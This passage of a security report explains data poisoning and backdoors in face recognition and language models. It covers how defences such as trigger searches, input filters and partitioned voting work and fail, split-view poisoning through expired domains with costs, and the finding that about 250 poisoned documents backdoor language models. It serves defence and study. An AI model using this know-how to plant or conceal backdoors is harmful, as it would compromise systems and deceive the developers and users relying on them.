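The last term penalises large patterns. Making a model identify every face as the same person should normally take a large change to the images. If a small change is enough for one particular person, that person is probably the target of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse works this way, and it found backdoors in only 10 of the 60 models summarised in the table. Sunglasses and bandanas cover much of the face, so a search for small patterns will tend to miss them.

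Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, add a second step. They paste each of 50 real accessories onto clean photos, at the position and size that best match the reconstructed pattern, and rank the accessories by how often each one makes the model give the target's name. In 50 models with backdoors, the top five suggestions included an object of the right kind and colour 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for trying every accessory in many positions. When the trigger combined two accessories, the rates fell to 20 per cent and zero respectively.

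Deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all proved harder. In a test with ten poisoned and ten clean models, the method detected 94 per cent of the poisoned ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. If 10 out of 1,000 models on the market had a backdoor, a buyer using this method would flag about nine of them, along with 495 clean models. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms reveal accidental weaknesses, where a clean model happens to react to some accessory. Those weaknesses may also deserve attention, but they are not evidence of sabotage.

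The attackers in this test used the same five kinds of accessory as the collection: sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches. An informed attacker would pick something else, such as a facial expression, but Raj and colleagues did not test such an attack.

The search also needs a list of identities, which an embedding model lacks. A tester could instead look for a pattern that brings different people's embeddings together:

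$$\max_v\;\underset{x,\,x'}{\text{average}}\;\cos\big(f(x+v),\,f(x'+v)\big)$$

where *x* and *x′* show different people. This would suit the accomplice attack, which depends on exactly that effect, but it would need testing. Another check compares two independently trained embedding models. A simple linear formula translates the embeddings of one into those of the other, and their similarity can then indicate a backdoor, even if both models have one. A bank would need a second model for this, but not the training data.

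### Spotting the trigger at login

Defenders can also examine each incoming picture instead of the model. STRIP blends the picture with random clean ones and checks how much the model's answers vary. Blending obscures a normal face, so the answers vary, but a strong trigger should keep producing the same name. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, with a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of clean pictures, STRIP caught only 11 to 41 per cent of those with physical triggers. Blending makes real objects fade, while the bright digital patterns in earlier tests remained visible.

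In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial AI models that can interpret pictures to look for suspicious stickers, make-up, accessories or noise, and flagged a picture if at least three models found something. On 200 pictures from two face datasets, this vote caught all 27 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 6 of the 173 clean ones. With so few poisoned pictures, the result is also consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10 per cent. One of the models, GPT-4.1, did better than the vote, making no errors on these pictures.

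The instructions to the AI models listed the kinds of trigger used in the test. The two attacks were also older ones that nobody had adapted to this defence. An attacker could test objects on the same public AI models and choose one that they don't flag. Ordinary glasses are a likely candidate, because a system that flagged everyone in glasses would be useless.

Wahida and colleagues also remove the trigger from flagged pictures by adding calculated noise until a clean classifier gives the correct name. They report success in every case. However, the method requires knowing the correct name, which is what an unattended login has to establish. It also needs a classifier trained on clean data, although they assume the defender has no verified clean data. The method may help repair a training set whose labels somebody has checked, but it is hard to see how it would work at a bank login.

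### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence that does not need to find the poison. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of *k* separate parts, and developers train one model on each part. The models then vote. An added picture ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winner has *N*₁ votes and the runner-up *N*₂, the result is safe against

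$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added pictures, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 70 of 100 models recognise a face as Anna, 20 as Ben and 10 as other people. The formula gives (70 − 20 − 1)/2, which rounds down to 24. In the worst case, 24 poisoned pictures turn 24 votes for Anna into votes for Ben, and Anna still wins by 46 to 44. A 25th could cause a tie. If the attacker alters existing pictures instead of adding new ones, each may leave one part and enter another, so the guarantee covers only 12 altered pictures.

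The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole method, which none of the filters and trigger searches above can offer. But it would be hard to achieve in the experiment of Chen and colleagues. Protecting against the 57 added pictures would require a lead of at least 115 votes, and so at least 115 models. With exactly 115, all would have to agree, and each would learn from about 5,200 of the 600,000 pictures, or about four per person. Models trained on so little data would make more mistakes and would rarely all agree.

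The protection was much weaker on the harder task. For at least half of the test pictures, the guarantee held against more than 500 added training examples on handwritten digits but only nine on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi did not test faces.

A bank could adapt the vote to embeddings by having each of 115 models compare the login with its own reference and requiring at least 58 matches. If no clean model accepts the attacker, 57 poisoned pictures can produce at most 57 false matches. ArcFace networks took 9 to 15 milliseconds per face, so at that speed running 115 models one after another would take between one and two seconds. The bank would have to train every model from scratch or from a trusted network, because a backdoor in a shared starting network could change every vote.

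Developers could also divide the data by supplier. One dishonest supplier would then influence only one model, however many pictures they sent.

### People who poison their own photos

Some people alter their photos before posting them, to protect themselves from companies that collect faces from the internet. Two free tools, Fawkes and LowKey, make small changes that move a photo's embedding away from the person's usual one. If a company builds its model or gallery from such photos, a new, unaltered picture of the person should no longer match.

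Both tools did well at first. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) reported that their tool prevented recognition at least 95 per cent of the time, or at least 80 per cent if the company also had some unaltered photos. It succeeded every time in their tests on commercial services. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reported that their tool cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1 per cent.

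*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) then showed that later models can undo the protection. A company can keep the photos and wait for a better recognition model that ignores the changes. To act sooner, it can run the public tool on its own pictures and train a model to resist it, or train a detector to find altered photos.

The person who posts a photo chooses the alteration once, and it must then work against every model built later. If each new generation of models had a one in five chance of defeating it, the chance that it still worked after five generations would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Updating the tool helps only with new photos, since the company already has the old ones.

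Attackers who poison training data have the same disadvantage if the developer keeps the data. The developer can recheck the old pictures with a filter invented years later and retrain without the ones it flags. Organisations that still run the earlier model keep its backdoor until they replace it.

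## Controls on who can change the training data

Access controls are meant to keep poison out of the training data by limiting who can add or change pictures and by recording every change. The filters and trigger searches in the previous section look for poison that is already there. Datasets that consist of web links are the most exposed, because anyone who buys an abandoned website can replace the pictures on it. In 2023, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.17 to 0.61 per cent of the pictures in each of three public face datasets. Checking each downloaded picture against a published hash defeats this attack, but in one large dataset it would also have discarded 62 per cent of the pictures still online. Access controls cannot stop a picture that was already poisoned when the developers collected and approved it.

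### Datasets made of links

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and users download the pictures from the original sites. This saves the maintainers storage costs and avoids some privacy and copyright problems. But a user who downloads from an address years later may get a different picture from the one the maintainers saw.

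Website owners rent their domain names. If an owner stops paying, somebody else can register the name and put any picture at the old address. The new owner can't change the picture's label, which remains in the maintainers' list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this attack split-view poisoning.

The team looked up every domain in each dataset from two data centres, in May and August 2022, to find out how much of the dataset was exposed. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. The table gives their figures for the three face datasets they studied, which all link photos to people's names, mostly those of celebrities.

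| Dataset | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

The shares that an attacker could buy amount to about 4,400 pictures in VGG Face, 610 in FaceScrub and 190 in PubFig. The percentage was lower for newer and larger datasets. The paper's text gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent across all the datasets, which differs slightly from its table, probably because the two use prices from different dates. An attacker with a smaller budget could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. That is roughly 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned pictures.

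An attacker who buys old domains has less control than Chen and colleagues had when they planted a glasses backdoor with 57 poisoned pictures. All 57 carried the target's name, but a domain buyer has to accept whatever names are in the list. If the 4,400 buyable pictures in VGG Face were spread evenly, they would make up only 0.17 per cent of each person's pictures, compared with about a ninth in Chen and colleagues' attack. Buying domains would be practical only against people whose photos came largely from abandoned sites, and Carlini and colleagues did not count how many such people there were.

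The researchers tested whether an attacker can succeed without changing the captions, using a model that matches pictures with text. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, the attack made a filter classify a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time. They did not train a face recognition model.

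People were also still downloading the old datasets. The team bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error message to every request, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, for signs of this attack and found none. The most suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who displayed advertisements.

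### Publishing a hash of every picture

The remedy is simple. When the maintainers collect a picture *x*, they compute its hash *H*(*x*) and publish it next to the link. A user who later downloads *x′* from the same address keeps it only if

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

The buyer of an expired domain can't produce a different picture with the same hash, so the user's software will discard any picture they substitute.

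The check also discards every picture that has changed for an innocent reason, such as a website compressing it again or uploading a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original files from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash, so the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.08 per cent of the dataset, or about 2,600 pictures. The check would therefore have discarded up to 700 pictures for each one that such an attacker could have replaced.

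A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep most of these pictures. However, attackers can make a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

Hashes also help only if someone checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig both came with hashes, while VGG Face had none. But the maintainers supplied no official download software, and of the six most popular third-party scripts for each dataset, only one per dataset could check the hashes. The FaceScrub script checked them by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate program. A developer could therefore have chosen a dataset with hashes and still trained on replaced pictures.

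### Link datasets since 2023

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, added hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the tool that sent about three quarters of the requests they received. But three datasets released after the warning became public had no hashes.

Developers still publish and use image datasets as lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading Incidents1M, a set of disaster pictures distributed this way. Theia's software rejects incomplete files and error pages, and replaces each dead link with another from the list. A poisoned picture on a repurchased domain would arrive complete, so it would pass those checks.

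Users now lose a lot of data to broken links alone. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a crawl in which 76.1 per cent of the downloads succeeded but only 39.6 per cent of the links gave a usable picture, mainly because many pictures were too small. Adding a hash check would reduce that share further, which is one reason users might leave it off.

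Maintainers avoid the problem if they store the pictures themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) can do this for 12 million pictures because they are understood to be free of copyright. Few face photos are free of copyright, and the people in them may object to a permanent public copy. A company that collects its own photos with consent can store them privately, but it then has to trust its own staff and suppliers.

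The prices are also out of date. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to AI systems, still cites the $60 figure as evidence that the attack is practical, but that figure is based on domain prices from July 2023. Since then, more domains have expired and new owners have bought others, so attacking a particular face dataset could now cost more or less.

### Seven controls inside an organisation

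Once a developer has a private copy of the data, outsiders can no longer change it through a link. The remaining risks come from employees, stolen accounts, suppliers and customers. The table lists seven controls.

| Control | Attacker it stops or hinders | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Limited write access | Outsiders, and employees who don't need to change data | Anyone with permission, or with a stolen account that has it |
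| Two-person approval | One dishonest employee or one stolen account | Two people working together, or a picture that looks harmless to both |
| Append-only log | Someone who wants to hide a change afterwards | An attacker who has finished before anyone reads the log |
| Signed dataset versions | Anyone who alters the data after approval | Changes made before the signature |
| Supplier checks | Suppliers with weak security or no record of their sources | A reputable supplier that was itself deceived |
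| Quarantine of new data | An attacker who needs the data to enter training quickly | Poison that the reviewers can't recognise |
| Separate storage for enrolment photos | Someone with access to only one of the two stores | A poisoned picture that staff copy across |

The first two controls reduce the risk more together than either does alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 employees can change the training data, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing their account to an attacker. If one account is enough, the chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent per year. Restricting write access to five people reduces it to 5 per cent. If every change needs approval from a second person, an attacker has to steal two accounts in the same year, and the chance of that is 1.7 per cent with 20 employees and 0.1 per cent with five. The calculation assumes that thefts are independent,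 but one convincing phishing email could catch several colleagues at once, so the real benefit of the second approval is smaller.

A log is useful only if the attacker can't edit it. One way to protect it is to include in each entry the hash of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The developer also has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the attacker can't reach it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends a signed, append-only record of this kind. Once the developer discovers a bad picture, they can use the log to find out who added it and what else that person added, though the log doesn't prevent poisoning.

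To sign a dataset version, the developer lists the hash of every picture together with its label and signs the list. The list must include labels because an attacker can poison a face dataset by changing names without altering any pictures. At 256 bits each, the hashes for the 5.8 million pictures that Deng and colleagues used would take up about 186 megabytes, so size is not a problem. The training software checks the signature at the start of each run. If the check fails, the NSA advises developers to stop the training and audit the whole database.

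Face recognition software crops and aligns each photo before training, so the result has a different hash from the original. The NSA recommends storing every permanent change, including resizing and cropping, as a new entry with a note of what was done. A developer can then trace an aligned face back to the original photo. If the log covers only the originals, an attacker could tamper with the cropped copies unnoticed.

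Enrolment photos need to be stored separately from the training data, so that an attacker who breaks into the training data cannot also replace a customer's reference photo. Separate storage also helps keep customers' photos out of the next training set. If a bank routinely added them, an attacker could open accounts and submit poisoned pictures through the normal enrolment process, without stealing anyone's password.

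### How much the controls help

The NSA recommends access controls but gives no figures for how much poisoning they prevent, and Carlini and colleagues did not test them inside an organisation. Neither work shows how much a measure such as two-person approval reduces the risk. The closest evidence in either is an estimate of the value of quarantine for text on Wikipedia.

Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month, and many developers train language models on them. An attacker who edits an article shortly before the copying software reaches it can get false text into the copy, even if volunteers correct the live article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this attack could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles, assuming that Wikipedia did not block the attacker. They also estimated from records of past edits that holding each article for a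 day instead of five minutes, and applying any corrections made in that time, would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

This result was calculated from past edits rather than from a trial of the delay. It also depends on Wikipedia's many volunteers, who look for false statements that a reader can recognise. A face dataset has no such community, and a picture of a man in sunglasses contains no visible mistake. Quarantining the picture for a day would help only if someone examined it or the developer learned of a break-in at its supplier during that time.

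### Pictures that were bad from the start

All seven controls govern what happens to a picture on its way into the dataset or afterwards, but none of them establishes that it was harmless to begin with. As with a signed model file, a valid hash or signature shows only that nobody has changed the picture since it was hashed or signed. The log records the day the picture arrived, even if it was already poisoned.

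Bad material can be in a dataset from the start. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion captioned pictures, later removed 2,236 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). These images were illegal rather than poisoned, but checking them against hashes computed when the list was built would only have shown that they were unchanged. The maintainers found them by comparing the dataset with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and web addresses. No comparable list can exist for a new backdoor, because its pictures are new.

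Requiring two people to approve a change helps only if they can see the problem. If each reviewer independently misses half of the poisoned pictures, adding a second reviewer cuts the share that gets through from 50 to 25 per cent. Both reviewers will miss every poisoned picture if the alteration is too faint to see. They would also approve poisoned pictures that are correctly labelled, such as a photo of a volunteer who was paid to wear certain glasses.

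Supplier certificates have the same limit. The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal statement that a supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier that has not noticed poisoned data can honestly sign this statement.

Developers therefore need to combine access controls with the filters and voting methods of the previous section, even though most of those filters did badly on real objects. Good provenance records also help if a developer later learns that one supplier sold poisoned pictures. The records show which datasets include those pictures and which models were trained on them, so the developer can remove that supplier's pictures and retrain rather than discard the whole dataset.

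### The experiment with 250 documents

How strict the controls need to be depends on how much poisoned data an attacker has to get past them. Researchers usually report this amount as a share of the training data, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) recorded it as a percentage for every attack it covered. If the share is what matters, larger datasets are safer, because an attacker needs more poisoned data to reach the same share.

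A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. The poison was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

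The number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training text, predicted whether the attack worked. The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked on models of every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained existing models on smaller datasets. In one test, a model learned to answer harmful requests if they included the trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the extensive safety training that companies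 do before releasing a model.

Anthropic adds that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In its view, an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting poisoned data into the training set, rather than the number of examples. An attacker who is sure that one web page will be included can make that page longer. If Anthropic is right, controls on who can contribute matter more than limits on how much each contributor can add.

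### Access rules for a fixed number

If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, spot checks become much weaker as a dataset grows. Suppose a developer examines 1,000 randomly chosen pictures and recognises any poisoned one among them. With *m* poisoned pictures in a dataset of *n*, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1000}$$

The table compares an attacker who needs 250 pictures with one who needs 0.25 per cent of the data.

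| Size of dataset | Chance of finding poison if 250 pictures are enough | Chance if the attacker needs 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 million | 22% | 92% |
| 10 million | 2.5% | 92% |

To keep the chance at 92 per cent in the largest dataset, the developer would have to examine about 100,000 pictures instead of 1,000.

Exempting small suppliers from audits would also fail if the limit were a percentage of the data. If a developer audited only suppliers who provided more than 0.1 per cent of a dataset of 10 million pictures, an unaudited supplier could contribute up to 10,000, which is 40 times the 250 the attacker needs. The developer should set the limit as a number of pictures instead. If no unaudited contributor may add more than 50, an attacker needs at least five accounts, and identity checks make those harder to open.

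If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, that would also undermine one piece of official advice. In May 2025, five months before the experiment, the NSA suggested adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison so that the model forgets it, provided there are few poisoned examples. In the models that Souly and colleagues trained, 20 times as much clean text did not stop 250 poisoned documents from working.

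### Why the result says little about face models

There is no reason to expect the number 250 to carry over to face recognition, because the experiment tested only language models. A language model learns to predict the next word, and each poisoned document contained hundreds of random words after the trigger. A face recognition model learns to place pictures of the same person close together, and a single picture is not equivalent to a document.

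The labels also matter. In a face dataset, the poison's effect may depend mainly on the number of clean pictures of the target person, rather than on the size of the whole dataset. Adding a thousand clean pictures of the target might then weaken the backdoor more than adding a million pictures of other people. In that case, neither a fixed number of poisoned pictures nor a fixed share of the whole dataset would describe the risk well.

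The older experiments on faces can't show whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned pictures or on their share of the dataset. Chen and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues used similar numbers of poisoned pictures in datasets of very different sizes, as we would expect if the number is what matters. But they also used different networks, triggers and training methods, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A proper test would train the same face model on datasets of several sizes with the same poisoned pictures, and measure the backdoor on people who were not in the training data. Until somebody does this, a developer of face models might still set limits as numbers of pictures rather than shares, because such limits take little effort and also work if the share turns out to matter.

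### The 2025 guidance from NIST and CISA

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), known as AI 100-2, sets out NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems. According to the National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), it defines terms, identifies open problems and describes ways to reduce the damage from attacks, including manipulation of the training data. It is mainly useful for agreeing on what "poisoning" means in a contract or test report.

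In a presentation, Vassilev says that poisoning about 0.001 per cent of the data can cause failures. That would be 58 pictures in a dataset of 5.8 million but 4,000 in one of 400 million, so a developer who relies on the percentage may overestimate how many poisoned pictures an attacker needs for a very large dataset.

The joint guidance is more practical. Its authors include the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Besides the logs, signatures and certificates described above, NSA and its partners recommend that:

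- maintainers of link datasets publish a hash of each item and download the data again from time to time to look for changes
- users check the hashes on download and discard whatever fails
- whoever changes a dataset signs the new version personally
- developers look for unusual examples before every training run
- organisations that can't examine web-crawled data properly do not use it.

For data collected from the open web, the guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. This could work for photos of celebrities, but most private people don't have the same photo on many sites, so a face dataset built this way would contain mostly famous people.

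The agencies admit that waiting periods work only if reviewers can recognise a malicious change, and that subtle changes may affect a model without being visible to people. They call filtering poison out of very large datasets "a best-effort endeavor".

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Some of this will become a legal duty in the European Union. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on components that somebody else has already trained (model poisoning). A company that builds its product on a public face model would therefore have to consider where that model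 came from, as well as its own data.

Whether the duty applies depends on what the system is for. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III, as adopted in 2024, includes remote biometric identification, such as a police camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist. It also includes systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics or try to recognise their emotions from biometric data. The biometrics entry excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A face login at a bank would normally be excluded, so Article 15 would not oblige its vendor to protect the training data. A poisoned model could still let an impostor into an account, so a bank that wants protection will have to require it in the contract.

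The amendment of July 2026 postponed Article 15. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys.

The EU AI Act doesn't tell providers which controls to use. According to a non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the measures should suit the system's risks and context, and a recital in the Act mentions "security controls" without listing any. Article 15 also provides for work on how to measure accuracy and robustness, but that paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. A provider with signed datasets and two-person approval could argue that it had taken appropriate measures, and so might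 one with only a password and a log. Until standards or court decisions settle which measures are sufficient, a buyer can't infer from compliance with Article 15 which controls a vendor has.
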